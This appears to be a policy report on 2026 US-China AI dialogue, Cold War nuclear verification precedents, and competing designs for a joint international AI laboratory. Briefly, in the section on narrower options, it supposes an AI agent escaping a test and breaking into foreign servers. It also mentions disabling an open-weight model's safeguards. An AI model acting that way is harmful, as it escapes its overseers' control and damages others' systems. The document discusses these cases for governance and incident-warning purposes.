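China's leaders present themselves as the side that wants to cooperate. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must be "secure and controllable". He also called for a just and equitable system of global governance and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars. In September, China called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

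These statements link safety to access to the technology. A laboratory that set safety standards but kept its models from Chinese researchers would therefore look to many in China like another trade restriction. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that Chinese state media have already accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) believed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that further restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

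Scholars have been more hopeful. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the presidents' meeting in May made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter aisafetychina reported similar optimism among the experts it followed.

Such statements are weak evidence of what China would share. The experts at the Brookings discussion disagreed about China's motives. Some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously only after seeing evidence of AI that matches people at most tasks, while others thought recent American models had already begun to change the policymakers' minds.

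### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva in May 2024 to explain their approaches to AI (Associated Press, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, 2024). Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Chinese officials wanted technical rather than political discussions, according to Quartz (2026).

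The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during wider trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson, who called the negotiations as a whole "candid, in-depth, and constructive". Xi visited the White House four days later, and the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The American announcement uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

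In November Bessent said that the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

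The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug, but also unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. The new American restrictions on remote access to chips took effect the same day. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported a further agreement on "minimum guardrails", but this report deserves caution without an official text to support it.

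The two governments have promised to talk and to warn each other, but none of these agreements gives either country's researchers access to the other's models.

### Rival groups and countries in between

While the United States and China talked, each was also gathering partners. The United States held a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June for Pax Silica, its supply chain initiative. On 16 July China signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The Dutch government has published another initiative and Britain has proposed one, both aimed at rules that the two powers might accept.

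| Initiative | Supporters | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the United States, the EU and Germany | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths |
| WAICO | 29 founding countries, including China's partners Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia | Cooperation on AI development, rules and technical standards |
| September call for control of frontier AI | Leaders and ministers of 21 countries, and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, incident reports and perhaps a new international body |
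| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain for the G20 | Human control of AI, incident reporting and independent safety checks |

Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, so the two groups don't divide the world completely. Neither is a research laboratory. At the Brookings discussion, some experts described WAICO, which has no Western members, as more about optics than clear commitments. Several questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. After the US government interrupted access to Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

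The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among those who signed the call of 22 September. They want qualified outside experts to have enough access to assess a model before its release. Stanciuc reported that under their proposal, a new UN-backed body could convene governments when AI crosses an agreed danger threshold. But the United States, China and Britain were among the countries that didn't sign, so a laboratory founded by the signatories would have to borrow nearly every frontier model from companies based elsewhere.

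The Manchester Compact has a better chance of reaching both powers because both belong to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham, the British prime minister, presents Britain as an honest broker. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) sets out the proposal. Independent safety checks would require testing methods that both the United States and China accept, and a joint laboratory could help develop them.

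Burnham admits that it won't be easy to find rules that both the United States and China accept, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), which cites The Economist. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs support from both countries. Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that American support will be hard to get. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, so Britain has about a year to persuade them.

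### Two nuclear explosions in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar measurement problem during the Cold War. In 1974 they signed a treaty to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Fourteen years later, neither had ratified it, largely because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion.

Soviet officials favoured seismology, which estimates an explosion's power from the waves it sends through the ground. The Reagan administration objected that the same bomb produces stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others, and preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. This method is more direct, but foreign scientists must come very close to a secret weapon to use it.

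In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure one of its explosions. Soviet scientists took their equipment to Nevada for an American test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, for a Soviet test on 14 September. In June 1990 the governments agreed new verification rules that allowed both methods and let the host fit devices to the cables to block signals that might reveal how the bomb worked. The treaty came into force that December.

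Several conditions made this possible. President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev both wanted an agreement. The treaty already set a numerical limit, and each side could check the other's compliance without learning the design. The visits were reciprocal and short, so neither country had to give foreigners permanent access. It also helped that in 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences had let a private American group install seismometers near the Soviet test site.

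The United States and China haven't agreed on an equivalent numerical limit for AI, such as a cap on a model's hacking ability or on the computing power used to train it, and an ability is much harder to measure than an explosion. They could still copy the 1988 method of trying both sides' instruments on the same event before arguing about whose were better.

### The weapons laboratories in the 1990s

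American and Soviet bomb designers also met through the experiment. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited Sarov and Snezhinsk, the closed cities where their rivals worked. Scientists from Los Alamos and Sarov soon began joint experiments on extremely strong magnetic fields. The Russians had a lot to teach on this subject, and both sides could discuss it without describing a weapon.

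From 1994, American and Russian laboratories worked together to guard plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which thieves might have sold to a terrorist group or another government. The American laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian institutes and helped them install fences, sensors and better systems for tracking the material. The work started faster than a parallel programme between the two governments, in which officials first had to negotiate access and other terms.

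Both countries feared the same thefts. Both also already knew how to build nuclear weapons, so scientists had less to fear from a careless remark. Russia also badly needed money. In 1996 the director at Snezhinsk killed himself after struggling to pay his staff. American funding kept scientists employed and gave Russian officials a strong reason to admit foreigners to places the Soviet Union had kept off maps.

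The arrangement weakened as Russia recovered. Its security services restricted visits, and some Russian officials resented being treated as aid recipients. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States cut back scientific contacts. That December, Russian officials told the Americans they would no longer accept help with most of the work on securing nuclear material. In 2016 Russia suspended a newer agreement on nuclear research. It kept the improved security systems, but American scientists lost most of their contact with the people who ran them.

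A similar programme with China ended much sooner. In the mid-1990s the American weapons laboratories began exchanges with their Chinese counterparts, and in July 1998 the two sides held a joint demonstration in Beijing of ways to protect nuclear material. The next year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges stopped, even though the joint work concerned locks, sensors and record-keeping.

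This is a discouraging precedent for a joint AI laboratory, because accusations of theft are already widespread. China also doesn't need American money as Russia did in the 1990s. And while the two nuclear powers had mature weapons that changed slowly, one new training method could give an AI company a real advantage. A joint programme would therefore have to offer both countries something useful early, and expect to lose political support at short notice.

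### Narrower options

The United States and China could do some of a joint laboratory's work without setting one up. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical best practices on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. They would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They also want technical experts to accompany senior officials, because the 2024 Geneva meeting stalled. Their plan avoids the most likely disputes, but best practices are only guidance and reveal little about what a developer's models can do.

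The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an agent escaped from a test in California and broke into servers in Shanghai, Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A useful warning would give the time of the escape, the systems affected and how engineers could recognise the agent. It could leave out the flaw the agent used to escape. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, which would be easier if the two sides had already used the channel for minor incidents.

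Joint work on verification would come closest to the 1988 experiment, and Bucknall and colleagues consider it among the easiest areas for rivals to share. American and Chinese engineers could build a small data centre in a third country and train a harmless model there. One team would try to measure how much computing power the training used, while the other tried to hide some of it. Then they would swap roles. If either team could hide 40% of the computing power, both governments would know that the method was too weak to enforce a strict limit on training. They would learn this without using a frontier model or revealing a company's secrets.

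Two national laboratories could also exchange selected results, in four steps:

1. They agree on a type of test and on how to report the score.
2. Both test the same open-weight model, to see whether their methods agree.
3. Each tests a frontier model from its own country.
4. Each sends the other a short code computed from its score and a secret random number. Only then do they reveal the scores and random numbers, so that each can check that the other didn't change its score at the last moment.

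The second step could show both teams whose elicitation methods are better, for example if the American team got the model to solve 30 of 50 hacking exercises and the Chinese team managed only 18. The third step depends on honesty, because the code proves only that a laboratory kept to its reported score. The laboratory might have tested a weaker model or not tried very hard.

The first exchanges should therefore concern claims that the other side can check. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested cooperating on incidents involving open-weight models, which suits this purpose. If a Chinese team reported that a simple change disabled a model's safeguards, an American team could download the model and test the claim. The two laboratories would need to keep the details private while they decided whom to warn.

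## Which laboratory design best withstands leaks and departures?

A laboratory that publishes everything has the least to lose when a member leaves, but it can't test unreleased models. A laboratory that does handle such models would best withstand leaks and departures if it kept that work apart from its open research and prevented any one member, including the host state, from running the models alone. None of the main proposals includes all of this, though several include parts of it.

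### Detailed beginnings, vague endings

Around the end of 2024, Brundage argued that the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI was the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that suited the interests of companies and governments. Supporters had not settled which countries would join, how they would make decisions, or whether the new body would replace existing companies or work alongside them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* likewise called the idea "a concept in search of detailed recommendations".

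Brundage sketched a design in which companies and countries would first build secure chips and data centres together, then agree on a safety plan, and only then pool their work on more powerful models. They could also join gradually, so that nobody would lose much if a partner backed out early. For example, one company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%.

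Other authors have filled in many of the gaps, including legal forms, budgets and voting shares, but Brundage's complaint is still fair about how a laboratory would close or lose a member. He asked how members could wind down a failed project gracefully but didn't answer, and later authors have written far less about that than about how to start one.

### Open and partly open laboratories

The simplest design is an open research centre. Chatham House suggested that a CERN for AI could negotiate access to the leading companies' models so that researchers could compare the models' safety, biases and robustness. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) outlined a multilateral institute with a laboratory at an established academic institution. The centre could publish its results and borrow CERN's rules on membership and exit. It would study models that anyone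 can download, or query company models that stay on the companies' own computers.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wants Europe to build its own models, proposed a partly open laboratory in its 2024 report *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues). The laboratory would have one main research campus and one to five computing sites. Most work would take place in an open tier with ordinary security. A restricted tier would hold models that cross a danger threshold, some defensive security research and a unit that collects reports of AI risks. Its security would meet levels 3 to 4 on RAND's five-level scale, so a state's most determined spies could probably still get in. The laboratory would store the model weights centrally and decide which employees could access them.

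*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 follow-up from the Centre for Future Generations, describes who could join. Full members would vote and have access to the restricted tier. At first they would be European countries and a few trusted partners, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. The laboratory would publish its safer models, license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous ones only on its own computers.

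The Centre is unusual in planning for misconduct. A member that passed on technology without permission or deliberately obstructed the laboratory could lose its vote, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership. The Centre doesn't explain how the remaining members would then divide the computers and files.

### Closed laboratories

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, examines a more tightly controlled laboratory. It is modelled on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, sealed facilities where scientists handle the deadliest viruses. The paper considers how to govern the laboratory, prevent leaks of sensitive information, and respond if research reveals a threat to global security. The comparison suits model weights better than findings, since guards can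 search people for a hard drive, as they can for a vial, but not for what they remember.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive plan, which would make the consortium the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set number of calculations. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴, which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had already exceeded about twentyfold.

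MAGIC would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and its computers would have no internet connection. Staff would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and each would see only part of the work. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and they could not take similar jobs after leaving. Even member governments would receive research only after the laboratory had vetted it. Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason for the vetting. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller, safer model, someone else could apply the method to the largest models and make them much more powerful.

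*Taking control* (2023) describes MAGIC similarly and proposes that it also help stop illegal AI development elsewhere. Neither work includes rules for what happens when a member leaves.

### Laboratories led by the United States

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies to train frontier models. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. The US government would consult its allies but make the decisions itself, and allies that disagreed could withdraw. The allies would use the finished models remotely, or an approved organisation in each country would receive the weights.

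Belfield compares this to the US-led F-35 fighter programme, in which partners received different amounts of technology depending partly on what they paid. Allies would accept such a junior role only if the alternative were worse, and Belfield thinks it might be, because a purely American project could leave them with no influence.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the allies more power. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and host half the computing power, but the most important decisions would need wider support. Members would hold the weights in encrypted form, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Every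 founder could also shut down the data centres.

Forethought, a research organisation, published the plan as unfinished work, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The plan still has the most useful idea in any of these proposals, that the members should protect the models from the host as well as from outsiders.

### One expulsion, six outcomes

A hypothetical joint laboratory has five members, each paying 20% of the budget. Two of them host computing sites of equal size. The laboratory has ten restricted projects, and each member's researchers work on two.

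In year three, one of the host states gives its armed forces a restricted method for making AI models better at hacking. The other four members vote to expel that state. That evening, its government sends officials to take over the site on its territory.

An open centre would never have developed the hacking method, so it would have needed another reason to expel the host. The officials would find expensive computers, public models and published papers. The remaining members would lose half their computing power but no secrets.

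In the tiered European laboratory, the officials would get the seized site's hardware and open research, plus the weights of the restricted models if those were held there. Full members have access to the restricted tier, so the other members should assume that the expelled government knows about all ten projects. Companies in that country may also have licensed copies of some models. European courts could still fine the country if it belongs to the EU, but they couldn't fine Canada.

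If the sealed laboratory always keeps the weights in guarded rooms and lets the officer on duty at each site erase them in an emergency, the outcome could depend on one person's courage over a few minutes. An officer who is a citizen of the host state might face prison for refusing an order from its government.

The MAGIC proposal favors one site but allows a small network. A host expelled from a two-site MAGIC would hold half of the world's legal capacity to develop advanced AI, and no company elsewhere would have a comparable model. The ban on outside development might no longer bind that host. Strict rules would have limited the host's researchers' knowledge to two projects, but the secrecy agreements would offer little further protection because a government is unlikely to imprison its own citizens for telling it what they know.

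Belfield would put the main computers in the United States, so the second site would have to be a smaller exception in an allied country. An ally that left would lose its remote access but could keep any weights its approved organisation held. Under Forethought's plan, the officials would find encrypted files they couldn't open alone. If the United States were at fault, expelling it would mean little under Belfield's plan, because the other members would in practice be the ones leaving.

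| Design | Who can use the weights afterwards | Restricted projects the expelled member knows | Staff from the expelled member | Computers and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open centre | Everyone, because the models were public | None exist | Can stay if another institution employs them | The host keeps its site; the others lose half their computing power |
| Tiered European laboratory | The laboratory; perhaps also the expelled host and its licensed companies | Up to ten | Could continue with open work | The host keeps its site, and may have paid for it |
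| Sealed international laboratory | The remaining members; also the host if nobody erases its copy | Two | Lose access at once | The host keeps its site |
| MAGIC with two sites | Both sides | Two | Subject to secrecy rules that their own government won't enforce | The host has half of the world's legal frontier computing |
| US-led, licensed weights | The United States, remaining allies and perhaps the expelled ally | Whatever the United States shared | Stay only if the United States agrees | The main computers remain in the United States |
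| US-led, split key | The remaining members, acting together | Whatever members shared | Stay only if the remaining members agree | The host keeps its site; members must settle its investment |

MAGIC has some of the strictest security, but its breakdown would be the most dangerous of any design. Concentrating the world's AI development in one organisation makes theft harder but a dispute with the host far more serious. The open centre is the best design on every measure except usefulness.

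### Splitting the key

Forethought's idea depends on a standard method in cryptography for dividing a secret among several people. In a simple version, the key is the number 7, and the laboratory draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

The laboratory gives one member the point where x is 1 and y is 10, and another the point where x is 2 and y is 13. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could start at any number. With both points, the members can calculate that the line rises by 3 at each step, so it starts at 7 when x is 0, and 7 is the key. To require four members, the laboratory uses a curve that takes four points to determine. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and a slightly different kind of arithmetic.

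Two-thirds of five members is 3.33, so Forethought's rule would require four. The expelled host would therefore need three accomplices to open the models, but the remaining members would need all four of their shares. If one government lost or withheld its share, the others could not open their own models.

The members should therefore agree beforehand to issue new shares after an expulsion. Any three of the four remaining members could then open the files, since two-thirds of four rounds up to three. They should also destroy their old shares, because the old key would still open the copy at the seized site.

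A split key protects only stored weights. To run a model, the computers must decrypt its weights, and the officials might arrive while it is running. Forethought would let other founders shut down the machines remotely, but whoever controls the building can cut the cable that carries the signal. A safer design would make the machines get fresh permission from the other members every hour and erase their memory if it failed to arrive, so that cutting the cable would stop the model.

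This still wouldn't guarantee safety, because engineers with physical access could do a lot in an hour and current AI chips are not built to resist them. Giving every member a shutdown switch also lets one angry government stop everybody's research. Requiring two members to agree would prevent that but slow the response.

### Orders from the host state

Host countries often promise international organisations that police won't enter their premises without permission. An AI laboratory would need that promise to cover its computers, files and keys as well. The promise should also last for perhaps six months after an expulsion, when the laboratory would need it most.

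A determined government could still break in. But the duty officer in the sealed laboratory would have a legal reason to refuse the government's orders, and the other members would have clear grounds for sanctions. The treaty should make an exception for emergencies, such as a fire or an AI agent attacking outside computers, because only the host can reach the building quickly.

The American order of June 2026 went to the supplier, so immunity for the laboratory's building would not have helped. If the laboratory borrows models, its treaty must also bind the countries where its suppliers are based.

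Under Belfield's plan, American agencies would run the security, which makes the host's power part of the design. This would probably protect the models well from everyone except the American government. Brundage suggests that the US National Security Agency might regularly test the defences, but warns that security services could take over the project, or appear to. The laboratory could let the agencies carry out test attacks and report to all the members, without giving the agencies any control over the keys.

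### Agreeing on the exit

The members also need to know what each will owe. Suppose each site in the example cost €1 billion, with €800 million for chips and networking and €200 million for the building. All five members paid equal shares of both sites. The Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of an AI chip at four years. If the chips and networking lose their value evenly over that time and the building keeps its value, each site is worth €400 million after three years, half of it in the building.

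The four remaining members own 80% of the seized site, worth €320 million. The expelled member owns 20% of the other site, worth €80 million, so it owes them the difference of €240 million. It would have owed €360 million a year earlier, when the chips were worth twice as much.

The remaining members would also have to replace its yearly contribution. If the annual budget is €500 million, each would have to pay €125 million instead of €100 million, or accept a smaller laboratory.

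Courts may be unable to collect the €240 million, so hosts could pay a deposit before construction begins. Alternatively, each host could pay for its own site, as the Centre suggests some might. The others would then lose less money in a dispute, but the host would have a stronger claim to the machines and might be more tempted to keep what was stored on them.

To protect secrets, the members would have to act much faster than CERN did when it broke with Russia. The director should be able to suspend a member's access for a few days on reasonable suspicion while the other governments examine the evidence. The Centre's graded penalties would help, because a member that had lost only its access might still settle the dispute and stay.

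The staff need protection too. Researchers from the expelled country could apply individually to work directly for the laboratory, though they should lose access to restricted material at first because their government might threaten their families. Foreign staff at the seized site would need a guarantee that they could go home.

These rules also have to reassure members that fear being expelled. A country won't spend heavily on a site if four rivals can expel it over an unrelated quarrel. The treaty could limit expulsion to serious breaches and require the other members to present evidence to an independent arbitrator. The arbitrator should not be able to restore access while the case continues, or an expelled member could use the delay to copy more material.

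### Reviewing publications

Member governments are poor candidates to decide which findings the laboratory may publish, because one might suppress a test that embarrassed its leading company and another might release a dangerous result to claim the credit. The Centre would have two independent expert boards advise the governments, and it would treat unexplained secrecy as a possible reason to end a research programme. Hausenloy and colleagues worry more about releasing too much and would vet research before even member states see it.

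An independent panel could guard against both dangers. Most of its members would come from outside the laboratory and the governments that fund it. A government could ask for a delay of, say, 60 days if it gave its reasons in writing, but it couldn't block a finding permanently.

The panel would be especially useful after an expulsion. In the example, secrecy no longer keeps the hacking method from a hostile army and may leave defenders unprepared. The panel should send the method to the affected developers within days. It might still advise against full publication, since criminals probably don't have the method yet. It should then reconsider every other finding that the expelled member knew.

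### An open division and a restricted one

The Centre's two tiers are a good start, but the open and restricted divisions would need separate networks and budgets, and preferably separate buildings. The open division could then survive even if a dispute destroyed the restricted one. It would do the work that is safe to publish and could admit almost any country. The restricted division would have a few members and study unreleased models.

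Within the restricted division, Brundage would limit the "blast radius" of a leaker or defector by keeping researchers to their own part of the work. In the example, this reduces the number of projects affected from ten to two. He admits that this restriction may go too far, because outsiders find it harder to trust an organisation whose own staff can't see what it is doing.

Governments would probably find the restricted division more exciting and gradually move money into it. The Centre would reserve at least 25% of its laboratory's resources for foundational research, because quick applications might otherwise crowd it out. A similar guarantee could protect the open division.

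Where to keep the restricted models would still be a problem, since nobody can know in advance which host will cause trouble. If they are all at one site, only one government could seize them instead of two, but the laboratory could lose all of them. A sensible compromise is to run them at one site and keep an encrypted backup at the other.

### Would an inspection body be better?

Some critics think a laboratory of any design would distract governments from enforcing limits on dangerous AI, because it would let leaders announce something impressive without restricting any company. These critics would begin with a treaty that sets limits, then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

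*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes such a treaty. It would halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The institute considers human extinction a serious risk.

Belfield explains why inspection might be feasible. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each restricted type of nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would check that countries regulated frontier training properly, and those that didn't could not import the best chips. Inspectors could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The inspectors would learn that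 someone was using the chip, but not what for.

An inspection body would also have fewer secrets to lose. A departing member might take some knowledge of how inspectors work, which could help it cheat, but it would not take a powerful model.

The usual reply is that inspectors need reliable tests, which a laboratory could develop and try to cheat. A treaty can't ban models above a danger threshold if three governments get different scores from the same model, as happened in the International Network's first joint exercise. Belfield treats the laboratory and the agency as partners, with the agency overseeing the US-led project and the organisations that hold its weights. MAGIC also combines a laboratory with limits on everyone else.

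The critics have the better argument against a European laboratory that would cost more than €30 billion and spend its first years catching up. Such a laboratory would compete with a treaty for money, experts and ministers' attention. Their argument is much weaker against a small laboratory that works on testing and verification, because a treaty would need its results.

The two institutions should have separate treaties, so that a country expelled from the laboratory is still subject to inspection. A newly expelled country is the one its neighbours most need to inspect.

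### More security or more members

Strict security excludes individual researchers as well as whole countries. Belfield describes government facilities that require citizenship and reject staff with close relatives in rival states. Employees may work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones or familiar software. Many AI researchers would refuse such conditions, and the remaining pool of candidates would be smaller and less international.

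The proposals differ on which countries to admit. Forethought's founding group includes the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and four countries important for making chips. It leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, to improve the chance that China joins later. The author concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unfair to most of the world. Belfield considers a joint American–Chinese project to train frontier models neither feasible nor desirable. Hausenloy and colleagues would invite every country to support MAGIC's ban but admit far fewer to its most advanced research.

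Belfield also ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These are one person's judgements, but the pattern is plausible, because partners make a project more acceptable but also give spies more targets.

More members also make a departure more likely. Suppose each has a 3% chance every year of leaving or being expelled, independently of the others. With five members, the chance that at least one goes in a given year is

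1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

Suppose each member country has a 3% chance of leaving in any given year, independently of the others. A laboratory with five members then has about a 14% chance of losing at least one within a year, and a laboratory with 20 members has about a 46% chance. Over ten years, these chances rise to 78% and more than 99%, if the laboratory replaces each member that leaves. The 3% is invented, and real crises often affect several countries at once, but a large laboratory should expect to lose a member and decide what to share on that basis.

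An open division can tolerate departures because a departing member takes only what everyone already has. A restricted division with 20 members would have to assume that each important secret will eventually reach a former member. It could reasonably share the scores from dangerous tests but should be much more reluctant to share the methods.
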